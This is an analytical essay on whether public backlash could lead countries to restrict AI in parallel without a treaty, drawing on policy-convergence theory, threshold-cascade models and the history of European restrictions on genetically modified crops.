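# Can domestic backlash produce parallel national restrictions on AI without a treaty?

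## What counts as convergence without a treaty

Parallel restriction happens when several states put similar limits on a technology without an agreement that obliges them to. Possible examples are European restrictions on genetically modified crops, national bans on human cloning and the closing of nuclear plants after reactor accidents. If voters in many countries turn against artificial intelligence (AI), over job losses or for some other reason, each government could come under pressure to limit it at home. Together, these limits could restrain AI internationally without any negotiation between states.

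Convergence without a treaty matters because negotiated limits are hard to reach. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He and President Xi went somewhat further in Shenzhen in November, when they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed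 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The US-China dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which appeared a week before the Shenzhen meeting. At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* attributes the difficulty of agreeing to a slowdown to a lack of trust. Washington would be unlikely to accept a freeze if it could not verify Beijing's compliance, and Beijing would be unlikely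 to pause while American firms held a lead.

Some people who want AI slowed therefore look to domestic politics. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in just the United States, or even just California, could pause the development of cutting-edge models. This in effect assumes that the United States is the only pivotal state, meaning a state whose refusal to restrict AI is enough to keep it advancing worldwide. *Is pausing AI possible*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites European opposition to genetically modified food and German opposition to nuclear energy as encouraging precedents, because the public prevailed over large industries after a well-publicised trigger event. People who expect AI to do a lot of good can see the same history as a warning, since a limit that voters demand because they are worried about work has no natural end date.

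### Five reasons why policies grow alike

Political scientists call the growing similarity of national policies "policy convergence." *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) reduces the existing explanations for it to five. Each pairs a stimulus with a response, and policies converge only if the response follows.

| Cause | Stimulus | Response | Example |
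|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Political demand or pressure from a stronger party | Submission | A government changes its trade policy to get a loan from the International Monetary Fund |
| International harmonization | Legal obligation under international or supranational law | Compliance | European Union members raise their standards to a minimum that EU law sets |
| Regulatory competition | Competitive pressure | Mutual adjustment | A government loosens a costly production rule after firms threaten to leave |
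| Transnational communication | A problem at home, a wish to conform, or pressure to look legitimate | Adoption of a model from elsewhere or one developed jointly | A government copies a neighbour's subsidy for renewable electricity |
| Independent problem-solving | Similar problems in several states at once | Similar responses that each state works out alone | Governments with ageing populations each change their pension schemes |

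A treaty would bring about harmonization. Imposition can happen without a treaty, but a government that restricts AI because a stronger one forced it to is not responding to its own voters. The other three causes are uncoordinated, meaning they require no negotiation, but governments act independently of one another only under independent problem-solving. Under regulatory competition, each government adjusts its rules because firms, goods or investment can move to other states.

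Transnational communication, too, depends on other states acting or speaking first. Holzinger and Knill count lesson-drawing as one form of it, in which a government asks whether a programme that works abroad would work at home. Other forms are joint work in expert networks, and the rankings and benchmarks that international bodies use to promote a favoured policy. Emulation, in which a state copies a policy because others have adopted it, is the form that matters most for restrictions on technology. A government may take the number of adopters as evidence that the policy is sound, or it may fear being left behind. Copying also takes little effort, and is more likely when a problem seems urgent and there is no time for analysis.

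A restriction that a state's own voters support should survive if a neighbouring country repeals its version. One that a government copied from a neighbour has weaker domestic support, and might never have existed if the neighbour had not acted first.

Holzinger and Knill illustrate independent problem-solving, or independent response, with people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying one another. But they also require that governments not know what the others have chosen. Taken literally, hardly any modern law could meet that condition, since ministries routinely read each other's legislation. A more usable condition is that the knowledge made no difference, meaning the state would have acted even if no other had.

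Facing the same problem does not guarantee that states will adopt similar policies. The political scientist Colin Bennett, whom Holzinger and Knill cite, held that a shared problem leads to a shared solution only if the problem itself requires a particular treatment and everybody recognises this. Few problems meet that condition. Nearly all ageing societies change their pension schemes, for example, but the new schemes may differ widely. Holzinger and Knill therefore expect shared pressure to produce only loose convergence unless the states are already alike in culture, institutions or economy. They also cannot predict whether the states will end up with strict rules or lax ones. Job losses would therefore not necessarily lead governments to restrict AI. One government might ban certain uses, another might pay for retraining, and a third might subsidise its own AI firms in the hope of keeping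 the new jobs at home.

### From domestic pressure to a law

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, offer a model that makes the difference between independent and interdependent choices exact. A government has an existing policy $i$ and is considering a new one, $j$. The payoff from any policy combines votes and conviction:

$$U = wV + (1-w)P$$

Here $V$ is what the policy earns in votes, $P$ measures how close it comes to what the government itself wants, and $w$ is the weight on votes, which may rise as an election approaches. The government also cares whether a policy works. Let $m$ be the effectiveness of the existing policy and $n$ that of the new one, each between 0 and 1. Reform costs $C$, which covers the search for an alternative and the work of putting it in place, and it succeeds with probability $p$. The government tries to change course when

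$$nU_j - mU_i > \frac{C}{p}$$

The same inequality applies whether a state acts independently or follows others. If it acts independently, domestic conditions determine all the values. In diffusion, where one government's choice affects another's, the values depend on what other governments do. For example, a neighbour's success with a ban might raise $n$.

A backlash works mainly through $V$, the votes that a restriction would win. Popularity alone will seldom be enough, because $n$ multiplies the whole payoff. Ministers who expect a restriction to fail will value it little, however well it polls. Problems that do not involve public anger can also move a government by lowering $m$. Braun and Gilardi give the example of left-wing parties that reluctantly cut back welfare states because slower growth and ageing populations had made the old arrangements less effective.

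The probability $p$ depends partly on veto points, which are institutions such as a second chamber or a court that can block a change in policy. Suppose the left side of the inequality is 0.30 and the cost of reform is 0.20 in two countries. In the first, which has few veto points, $p = 0.8$, so the hurdle $C/p$ is 0.25 and the government goes ahead with reform. In the second, a hostile upper house lowers $p$ to 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.40 and the government keeps its current policy. Policies can therefore differ widely even when the public is equally angry in both countries.

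### Degree, direction and scope

Holzinger and Knill measure the degree, direction and scope of convergence. Degree is how much the spread of national policies, measured by standard deviation, falls between two dates. Direction is whether the average policy moves towards stricter or laxer rules. Scope is how many of the countries and policies studied converge.

The degree and direction of convergence can vary independently. In an invented example, six states have rules on some technology, and each rule gets a score from 0 (no restriction) to 4 (a complete ban).

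| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| First case, after | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Second case, before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| Second case, after | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.26 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. At the end of the first case, every state is half a point from the mean of 3.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5. It has fallen by about two-thirds while the mean has more than doubled, which Holzinger and Knill would call convergence at the top. In the second case, every state tightens its rules by one point. A newspaper could correctly report a wave of restrictions, but the states are as far apart as before. Holzinger and Knill describe this as movement in the same direction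 without convergence.

Whether restrictions appear to converge can depend on which countries are counted. Suppose the first case also included four states that start with no restriction and keep none. The spread among the original six still falls from 1.49 to 0.50, but the spread among all ten rises from 1.41 to 1.76 because the six have clustered far from the other four. A claim that "countries are converging on limits" therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies which countries are included. For AI, it matters a great deal whether the four that stay at zero include a pivotal state.

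*Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter by Holzinger and Knill, describes measures besides the standard deviation, and these can give different results. One is whether laggards catch up with leaders. In the first case they do, since states A and B rise three points while F stays the same. Another is how much the ranking of countries changes, which would be little here because no state overtakes another. One can also measure the distance to a chosen model. If the model is a complete ban, the average distance in the first case falls from 2.33 points to 0.5.

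Whether policies count as similar also depends on the level of detail compared. In the same chapter, Holzinger and Knill distinguish the presence of a policy from its instruments and from the settings of those instruments, such as the level of a tax or an emission standard. They expect most convergence on presence and least on settings. For example, two states may both have "an AI law" even though one requires a label on machine-written text and the other forbids employers to dismiss staff by algorithm. Holzinger and Knill compare the policies that governments adopt, rather than their effects, and warn that adoption is a poor guide to implementation.

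### Separate causes or copying

Even if the spread falls and the average rises without a treaty, the states may have copied each other. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after an exchange in Victorian anthropology. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. For example, naming a parent after a child coincided 22 times with husbands living with their wives' families, while Tylor expected 11 by chance. He took such patterns as evidence of causes common to all humanity. In the *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, the statistician Francis Galton objected that peoples might have borrowed a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case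 they were not separate pieces of evidence.

The objection applies to restrictions on technology. If six states limit AI after protests at home, but five of them copied the first, there may be only one independent case of backlash leading to limits.

It is equally easy to see copying where there was none. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a mathematical model of governments trying out policies. In one, governments learn from each other's experiments, and in the other only from their own. The two versions were so alike in important respects that the paper concludes much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. Adam (2015) notes that most empirical studies nonetheless find that governments' choices depend on one another. Braun and Gilardi call similar but separate decisions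 "spurious diffusion". They add that domestic causes and foreign influence commonly occur together, so it often makes sense to ask how much each contributed to a real case.

Four tests help to answer that, whatever the technology:

1. Did a treaty or supranational law oblige the state to adopt the restriction? If so, the case is one of harmonization, even if the public was also in favour. A law that merely permits states to restrict leaves the decision at home.
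2. Did domestic pressure come before the law? Protests, polls, strikes and lost elections all count, provided that they can be dated. If opinion hardened only after the government had acted, something else moved the government.
3. Did states cite or copy each other? Ministers' speeches may name a foreign model, and two laws may share the same wording or the same odd threshold.
4. Did states without the pressure abstain? If calm countries adopt the same limit as angry ones, anger is a poor explanation.

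None of these four tests settles a case by itself. Dates are less decisive than they look, because politicians often act on a protest they can see coming. Citations can also mislead, because governments, as Bennett observed, sometimes point to a foreign example to justify a conclusion they had already reached. A foreign law may also have prompted the domestic protest, in which case a state would pass the second test even though its restriction was partly due to emulation. The comparison with calm states is probably the most informative test, since only it shows what happens when the supposed cause is missing. It fails when a common shock, an event or trend such as a reactor accident, hits every state at about the same time and leaves no calm ones to compare.

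### What a restriction on AI restricts

States can restrict AI's development, deployment or infrastructure, and a law aimed at one may leave the others untouched. Development restrictions limit the building of more capable AI, for instance by forbidding companies to train models above a certain size. PauseAI hopes for a ban of this type. Deployment restrictions limit the use of AI for given tasks, such as diagnosing patients or driving lorries. Infrastructure restrictions limit the construction of the data centres on which AI runs, and a town council may be able to impose one through its planning rules.

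These restrictions address different grievances. A driver whose job is at risk gains from a limit on driverless lorries but gets little direct help from a halt to a data centre two states away. The neighbours of that data centre, who worry about electricity bills or water, may have no objection to AI in hospitals. A dozen countries could therefore restrict AI in response to public anger without restricting its development, which is the part that matters to people worried about the most powerful systems. Strictness scores can be compared or added only within one type of restriction, because a ban on AI in hiring and a moratorium on data centres have no common scale.

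Governments can also roll back restrictions by weakening or repealing them later, either openly through a new law or quietly through exemptions. A study that counts only adoptions will miss these rollbacks and overstate how much convergence lasts. Gilardi (2016) treats convergence as an outcome and diffusion as one of the processes that may lead to it, and notes that researchers can study the abandonment of policies in the same way as their adoption. The four tests therefore apply to rollback as well, since a government may drop a limit because its own voters have stopped caring or because a neighbour dropped one first.

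## When a state gains by restricting alone

A government that limits a technology bears some costs whatever other states do. It may bear a further cost if firms, investment or skilled workers leave for countries without the limit. Braun and Gilardi's inequality leaves that further cost implicit, but a simpler one can separate it out. A government restricts if

$$b > c + ds$$

Here $b$ is the state's political gain at home, and $c$ is the direct cost of restricting, such as enforcement and the forgone benefits of the technology. The term $d$ is the competitive loss the state would suffer if it restricted and none of its rivals did, and $s$ is the share of rivals that have not restricted. The political gain must exceed the right-hand side, which falls from $c+d$ when no rival has restricted to $c$ when all have.

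If $d$ is near zero, a government gains by restricting AI when $b$ exceeds roughly $c$, whatever other states do. Parallel restriction then requires only that this be true in many countries at about the same time.

If $d$ is large and $b$ is small, no government restricts first. Suppose that $c=1$, $d=4$ and $b=3$ for each of five governments. The first to restrict would gain 3 but lose $c+d=5$. If all five restricted together, each would gain 3 and lose only 1, so an agreement could help them all. If $b$ were below 1, an agreement would achieve nothing, because no government would want the restriction even if every rival adopted it.

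### How one restriction can lead to the next

Between these extremes, one state's restriction reduces the political gain the others need to restrict too. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, five states have $c=1$ and $d=4$ as before, but different political gains.

| State | Political gain, $b$ | Rivals already restricting | Hurdle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0 of 4 | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 | Restricts |
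| B | 4.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 | Restricts |
| C | 3.6 | 2 of 4 | 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 | Restricts |
| D | 2.8 | 3 of 4 | 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 | Restricts |
| E | 1.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 + 4 × 0 = 1 | Restricts |

Only A would have restricted if no other state had, yet all five end up with a restriction. If B's gain were 3.8 instead of 4.5, A would still restrict, lowering the hurdle for the others to 4. But none of them has a gain above 4, so A would be the only state to restrict. The average gain across the five states would fall by only 4%, from 3.68 to 3.54, while the number of restrictions would fall from five to one.

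The example adapts a model of crowds from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that must join before the person sees more benefit than cost in joining. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the riot ends with one broken window. Likewise, the five states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 rivals, and lowering B's gain to 3.8 raises its threshold from 1 to 2.

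Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Similarly, one country can restrict a technology alone even when people in several others feel strongly about it, and a wave of restrictions may include countries where few people care. State E has little domestic pressure and restricts only because all its rivals have. If we test the backlash explanation by checking whether calm states abstained, State E's law would count against it, even though backlash started the sequence. Such a cascade belongs under regulatory competition among the five causes of convergence, because each state after the first adjusts to its rivals.

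A small agreement may be enough to restart a stalled cascade. Suppose B's gain is 3.8, and B and C promise each other to restrict together. Each would then have two restricting rivals, A and its partner, and would face a hurdle of 3, which both can clear. D and E would follow without having signed anything. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) summarises research by Genschel and Plümper which suggests that the number of countries needed also mattered in finance. Strict capital requirements for banks spread because a few countries benefited from adopting them together, and the benefits grew as others joined. The European Community failed to agree on a common withholding tax on interest, which made sense only if many countries took part.

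Cascades can also run backwards. Suppose all five states have restricted and A's voters then lose interest, so that its gain drops below 1 and it repeals. E now faces a hurdle of 2 and repeals too. The hurdle for D then rises to 3, so D repeals, followed by C and B. A smaller drop in A's gain would have had no effect, because A needed a gain above 5 to start restricting but needs only a gain above 1 to continue while the others keep their limits. A restriction is sure to survive repeal elsewhere only if $b$ exceeds $c+d$, which in this example was true only of A.

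### Rules on products and rules on production

The size of $d$ depends partly on whether a rule regulates products or how they are made. A product rule, such as a limit on car exhaust, covers all goods sold in a market, so foreign manufacturers must also meet it to sell there. A process rule, such as a limit on what a steelworks may emit, covers only production within the country. Foreign steelworks don't have to comply, so they can undercut domestic ones.

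Product rules can become stricter through trade. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, most other American states soon followed. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). According to Vogel and Kagan, firms that have redesigned their exports for a strict market often lobby for the same rule at home, because it lets them make one version for everyone and puts domestic competitors that have not yet adjusted at a disadvantage. In the model, this lobbying raises $b$ in the exporting country, and $d$ may turn negative.

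Vogel and Kagan conclude that the effect is most likely when the market with strict rules is large compared with the exporter's home market and adjusting costs little compared with the value of access. When Europe banned hormone-treated beef, for example, the United States kept its own rules because compliance would have been expensive.

For process rules, the traditional fear is a "race to the bottom", in which governments compete for business by loosening their rules. The standard example is American company law. A company can incorporate in any state and operate in all of them, so states relaxed their requirements to attract incorporation fees, and Delaware won that competition. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan cite, pointed out that a buyer cannot tell steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made in a clean one. Producers abroad therefore have no commercial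 reason to adopt the stricter process.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the California effect to the European Union. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that EU rules spread around the world without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. A shorter version, Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), gives five conditions for this:

- The jurisdiction has a large market.
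- It has the capacity to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and not something mobile, such as capital.
- Firms find it impractical to follow different rules in different places.

Mergers fully meet the last condition, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. The EU's prohibition therefore stopped General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, even though American authorities had cleared it. Employment rules do not meet the condition, because a company can follow European rules on pay and working hours in Europe and lower standards elsewhere. Bradford therefore does not expect labour rules to spread this way.

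Labour rights may be a partial exception. Brian Greenhill and co-authors found that a country's collective labour rights depend more on those of its trading partners than on its overall openness to trade. A country that exports mainly to countries with strong labour rights tends to have stronger rights. Importing countries with strict standards may therefore have some influence even over how goods are made.

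The Brussels effect is convergence without a treaty, but it does not require a backlash in the countries that follow. Often firms change their products worldwide and no other government passes a law. Where a government does adopt the European rule, its exporters may have asked for it while its voters were indifferent. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticizes the spread of EU-style digital rules as "regulatory imperialism" and argues that they raise costs for local firms. The effect may be weakening. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* points to growing evidence that technology firms will withhold services from Europe or offer a worse version there, though it says the EU can still exert a strong influence.

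Restrictions on AI can be product rules or process rules. A safety test for chatbots sold in a country is a product rule. A law that stops an insurer from replacing its claims staff with AI is a process rule, because customers would receive much the same letter either way. The insurer could avoid the law by moving its claims office abroad. A limit on training large models is also a process rule, unless the state bars the sale of models trained elsewhere. Rules meant to protect jobs will mostly concern how work is done, so voters angry about job losses may demand the restrictions that trade is least likely to spread. Firms are much less likely to relocate work that has to be done locally. A haulage firm cannot move a domestic delivery route abroad to avoid a ban on driverless lorries, although its customers may have to pay more.

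### What happened to environmental rules

Environmental policy is the best-studied test of these ideas, and it gives little support to the race to the bottom. Vogel and Kagan report that most research finds environmental rules have had little influence on where firms locate, mainly because compliance is cheap relative to other costs, which corresponds to a small $d$ in the model.

Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, counted every change to 17 environmental standards in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter, including cases where a country set a standard for the first time. The pattern was nearly the same for process rules, where 229 of 253 changes were upward. Sixteen of the 53 downward changes merely reflected a new way of measuring car emissions. But Holzinger and Sommerer note that competition drives down taxes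 on capital, which can move more easily than a power station.

The fact that policies grew stricter does not explain why they became alike. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tried to weigh the causes. They compared 40 policies in 21 European countries, the United States, Mexico and Japan at four dates from 1970 to 2000. For each of the 276 pairs of countries, they scored whether the two both had a given policy, whether they used the same instrument and how close their limits were, then combined the scores into a single percentage. Average similarity rose from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 2000.

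A regression then estimated how strongly each possible cause was associated with convergence, holding the others constant. The table gives the results in percentage points of added similarity per decade. For the two measures of institutional ties other than EU membership, the figure is the effect of a typical difference between pairs (one standard deviation).

| Cause | Measure | Added similarity per decade |
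|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | Both countries belong to the EU | 3.0 points |
| Harmonization | Both joined the same international institutions, weighted by how binding these are | 4.0 points |
| Communication | Both belong to the same institutions, weighted by how much contact these involve | 3.6 points |
| Competition | Trade between the two, and openness of their economies | No clear effect |
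| Domestic demand | Green parties, a national Greenpeace office, political freedom | No clear effect |

Communication therefore mattered about as much as law. For example, no binding international rule covered the heavy metals that factories discharge into rivers and lakes. National limits on these discharges were rules on how goods are made, so they should have been vulnerable to competition. But they became stricter and more similar across countries, largely because officials exchanged information, and Hungary copied Germany's limits.

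These results look discouraging for anyone who expects domestic pressure alone to align national policies, but less so for policies that no international law required, which are the relevant ones here. By 2000 the average non-binding policy was in place in 70% of the countries, against 86% for policies with a binding standard. When Holzinger and colleagues analysed the non-binding policies separately, the estimated effect of communication fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. But pairs in which both countries had a Greenpeace office converged by almost 10 points more per decade than other pairs. An office is a crude sign of public demand, but the result suggests that domestic movements matter more when international law does not require the policy.

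The method may also understate independent responses. The regression includes a separate term for each decade, partly to account for the worldwide rise of environmentalism in the 1970s. If voters everywhere became worried at once and governments reacted, that term would absorb much of the effect, leaving little to be attributed to the domestic variables. A simultaneous backlash against AI would be just as hard to detect with this method.

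States can adopt policies on the same subject without being legally required to, but those policies may differ in strictness. In the same study, communication made countries more likely to have the same policies but did not bring their exact limits closer together. Holzinger and colleagues also warn against generalising from environmental policy, which started from almost nothing in the 1970s.

National restrictions can also be a step towards a binding rule. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest a "race to Brussels", in which governments facing competition seek common European standards to avoid undercutting one another. Between 1983 and 1987, the number of countries in their sample with limits on sulphur dioxide from large power and heating plants rose from 9 to 14, and an EU directive followed in 1988. This sequence fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish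 the governments' motive.

### Where the model is too simple

Governments act on their estimates of $b$ and $d$, which can be wrong. Loud protests may convince ministers that a restriction will win more votes than it does. Vogel and Kagan describe a possible "political drag" in the other direction, in which governments overestimate the damage to competitiveness and hold back from rules their citizens want. One such error can stop a cascade. If B in the original example believed that $d$ was 5 when it was 4, it would put its hurdle at 4.75 after A's move and stay out, and every state after it would stay out too.

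The model also assumes that a state gains nothing when its rivals restrict. In practice, it may attract the firms that leave them. Suppose a state that holds out could gain up to $g$ in this way, in proportion to the share of rivals that have restricted. The condition becomes

$$b > c + ds + g(1-s)$$

With $g=1$, the first four states still restrict but E does not. With $g=4$, the hurdle stays at 5 no matter how many states have restricted, and only A restricts. An agreement would then need enforcement as well, because each member would be tempted to leave and profit from the others' restraint.

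Finally, a government that sees AI as a matter of national security may care about only one rival. Suppose C and D in the original example watch only each other. A and B restrict as before, but C and D each still face a hurdle of 5, and E does not restrict because half its rivals have not. Further restrictions by smaller countries would not change C's or D's decision. If C and D came to an agreement, however, both would restrict and E would follow.

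## Consumer rejection: European restrictions on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants into which developers have inserted genes, often from another species. The first two to reach world markets in bulk, in 1996, were a soybean that survives the weedkiller Roundup and a maize that produces its own insecticide. American farmers adopted them within a few years. In Europe, most members of the European Union (EU) eventually banned their farmers from growing the one GM maize that EU law allowed. No treaty required this, and public hostility came before most of the bans. But the governments acted under shared EU rules, which let a few of them block new crops for everyone and later gave each an easy way to opt out.

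### From soy shipments to a moratorium

The EU adopted cautious rules on GM organisms before the public turned against them. A 1990 directive required a risk assessment before anyone could plant or sell a GM organism. It also let a member state "provisionally restrict or prohibit" an approved product if the state had good reason to think it dangerous. Yet most European governments of the early 1990s favoured the technology because they expected it to make farming more competitive, according to Lynch and Vogel's *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (2001). The early resistance came from a few governments, such as those of Denmark and Austria, which objected in the mid-1990s to a British company's GM oilseed rape.

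Two events in 1996 changed the politics of GM food in Europe. In March the British government said that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Late in the year, American soy containing GM beans arrived. The GM beans made up only about 2% of the harvest, but exporters had mixed them with the rest, and more than half of all processed foods contain soy. European retailers demanded separate shipments, and the German division of Unilever cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes. BSE had damaged trust in the officials who now vouched for GM food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Seifert, in *The Transatlantic Conflict over Biotechnology and the Hegemony of Physical Risk*, describes a "cascade of national mobilisations" that followed and pushed several governments into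 a hard line.

The shipments probably did not create the worry. Lynch and Vogel cite surveys from before and after on the share of consumers who saw genetic modification as a serious hazard or risk:

| Country | 1995 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

The first survey asked about health in general and the later one about food, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign of a general rise in worry, and Europeans were far more worried than Americans before any GM soy arrived. More likely, people began to think about the subject more often and now had something to act on, with a product in the shops and companies to blame.

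Shops gave in to consumer opposition before most governments did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced a range without GM soy. Sainsbury's and other supermarkets then removed GM ingredients from their own brands. Monsanto, the American company that developed the soybean, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France, and the share of British consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign. In January 2000 the EU settled on a mandatory label for food with at least 1% GM content, but by then hardly any such food was left on the shelves.

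France is the clearest example of a government changing its position after consumers rejected GM crops. Its agriculture ministry approved a GM maize in 1996 with the support of the main farmers' union, and at one point France was the only member state to vote to let farmers grow it. But in June 1999 it joined Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that it would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

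Five of the EU's then 15 governments were enough to hold up new GM crops in every member country, including those whose governments wanted the crops. Votes were weighted roughly by population, and an approval needed 62 of the 87. The five held 30, which left at most 57. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could decide for itself when governments were deadlocked, but it was unwilling to force approvals through. In 2000 it promised to restart them once new rules were in place, Seifert reports, and it approved the first product in May 2004.

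### Why campaigners won in Europe and not in the United States

Theories of regulation usually predict that producers will beat consumer groups, because a few large firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of shoppers who each have little reason to make the effort. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) explains why the opposite happened in Europe, and *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) gives a fuller version of the argument.

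It begins with public outrage, which Bernauer defines as negative views of the technology combined with low trust in regulators. Outrage helped environmental and consumer groups recruit supporters and run campaigns. These groups could press their case with national governments and several EU bodies, all of which had a say. The campaigns split the producers, because biotechnology firms wanted open markets, while supermarkets and food manufacturers depended on shoppers' goodwill and came to support stricter rules. Retailing was also more concentrated in Europe than in the United States, so campaigners could presumably change much of the market by persuading a few chains.

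In the United States, three federal bodies made most of the decisions, farmers and food companies continued to side with the biotechnology firms, and there was little outrage. In a *Time* poll of January 1999, 81% of respondents wanted mandatory labels on GM food, but that August only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets were already selling it. Most Americans would have supported a restriction, but this had little effect because few were angry about the subject or even aware of it.

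Bernauer adds a second process, "ratcheting up", which depends on the EU's common market. Stricter countries threatened to keep GM products out, which put free trade in food within the EU at risk. More lenient governments cared more about that trade than about GM crops, so they repeatedly accepted tighter EU-wide rules. American states have much less freedom to set their own rules on GM crops, so a state that opposed the crops could not have started the same process as easily. The lenient governments gave way to protect a shared market, whereas California's car standards led to trading up because exporters had already adjusted.

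The account is persuasive, but it rests mainly on two cases that differ on every factor it considers. Europe had more outrage, more points of access and a weaker producer coalition, so the comparison cannot show whether outrage alone would have been enough.

Europeans also gave up little by restricting GM crops. The crops offered shoppers almost nothing, since the new traits were meant to help farmers. Bernauer cites an estimate that full worldwide adoption would cut maize prices by at most 4.9% and soybean prices by 1.7%. Fewer jobs depended on the technology in Europe than in the United States. Just Food reports figures from Lynch and Vogel for 1996–97, when the EU had 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees and the United States had some 1,300 with 153,000. Restricting AI would be different because many voters already use it and would notice if it were gone.

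### Was it protectionism or culture?

Lynch and Vogel find little sign that European farmers gained from the restrictions on GM crops, and Bernauer also rejects protectionism as the driving force. American officials and companies often said that Europe's safety concerns were an excuse to shut out competitors, and the American share of European maize imports did fall from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, at a cost of about $200 million a year. But Europe was nearly self-sufficient in maize. It grew only 6–12% of the soybeans it used and needed imported soy for animal feed, so restrictions raised its livestock farmers' costs. European firms such as Novartis and Zeneca also lost sales. France, the member state most attentive to its farmers, was at first a leading supporter of GM crops.

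Seifert offers a subtler economic explanation. American agriculture competes on price in world markets and needs constant gains in productivity. European agriculture relied on subsidies and had struggled with surpluses of milk, butter and wine, so it had less use for a technology that promised higher output. This helps explain why governments could give in to public anger, though not why the public was angry.

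Americans were more cautious than Europeans about risk until the mid-1980s. Lynch and Vogel point out that the United States approved new drugs more slowly than Germany or Britain and banned several pesticides that British regulators permitted. In 1989 a campaign led it to ban Alar, a chemical used by apple growers, on thin evidence of a cancer risk. A lasting difference in national character, such as the common claim that Europeans care more about natural food or fear new technology, therefore cannot explain why Europe later became the more cautious side. Lynch and Vogel attribute the reversal to a change in how Europe handled risk, as the public lost confidence in regulators who had worked closely with industry. Attitudes to food may still have made GM crops an easy target once that confidence had gone.

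### From safeguard bans to a legal opt-out

While approvals stalled at EU level, some governments banned crops that the EU had already approved. They used the safeguard clause in the 1990 directive, and later its equivalent in the 2001 law that replaced it. Most of the bans concerned maize, especially Monsanto's insect-resistant MON 810. Austria banned it in June 1999 and Hungary in January 2005, according to GMWatch's *More EU states wary on GMO maize*. By April 2011, Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg had 22 safeguard bans in force between them.

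The Commission considered many of these bans unjustified but could not remove them. In June 2005 it asked national ministers to make five states lift bans or restrictions on eight products. The ministers refused by a qualified majority, their first against the Commission on GM organisms, as Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005) reported. Most of the governments in that majority had no ban of their own under challenge and were defending other countries' freedom to decide.

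Pressure from outside the EU achieved little more. The United States, Argentina and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and in 2006 the WTO ruled that the moratorium had broken trade rules. Approvals had already resumed by then, and Seifert notes that the complaint concerned only the deadlock, not the approval system behind it. Within the EU, national courts and the EU's own court found France's 2008 ban on MON 810 illegal in 2011, but the French government reinstated it the following year.

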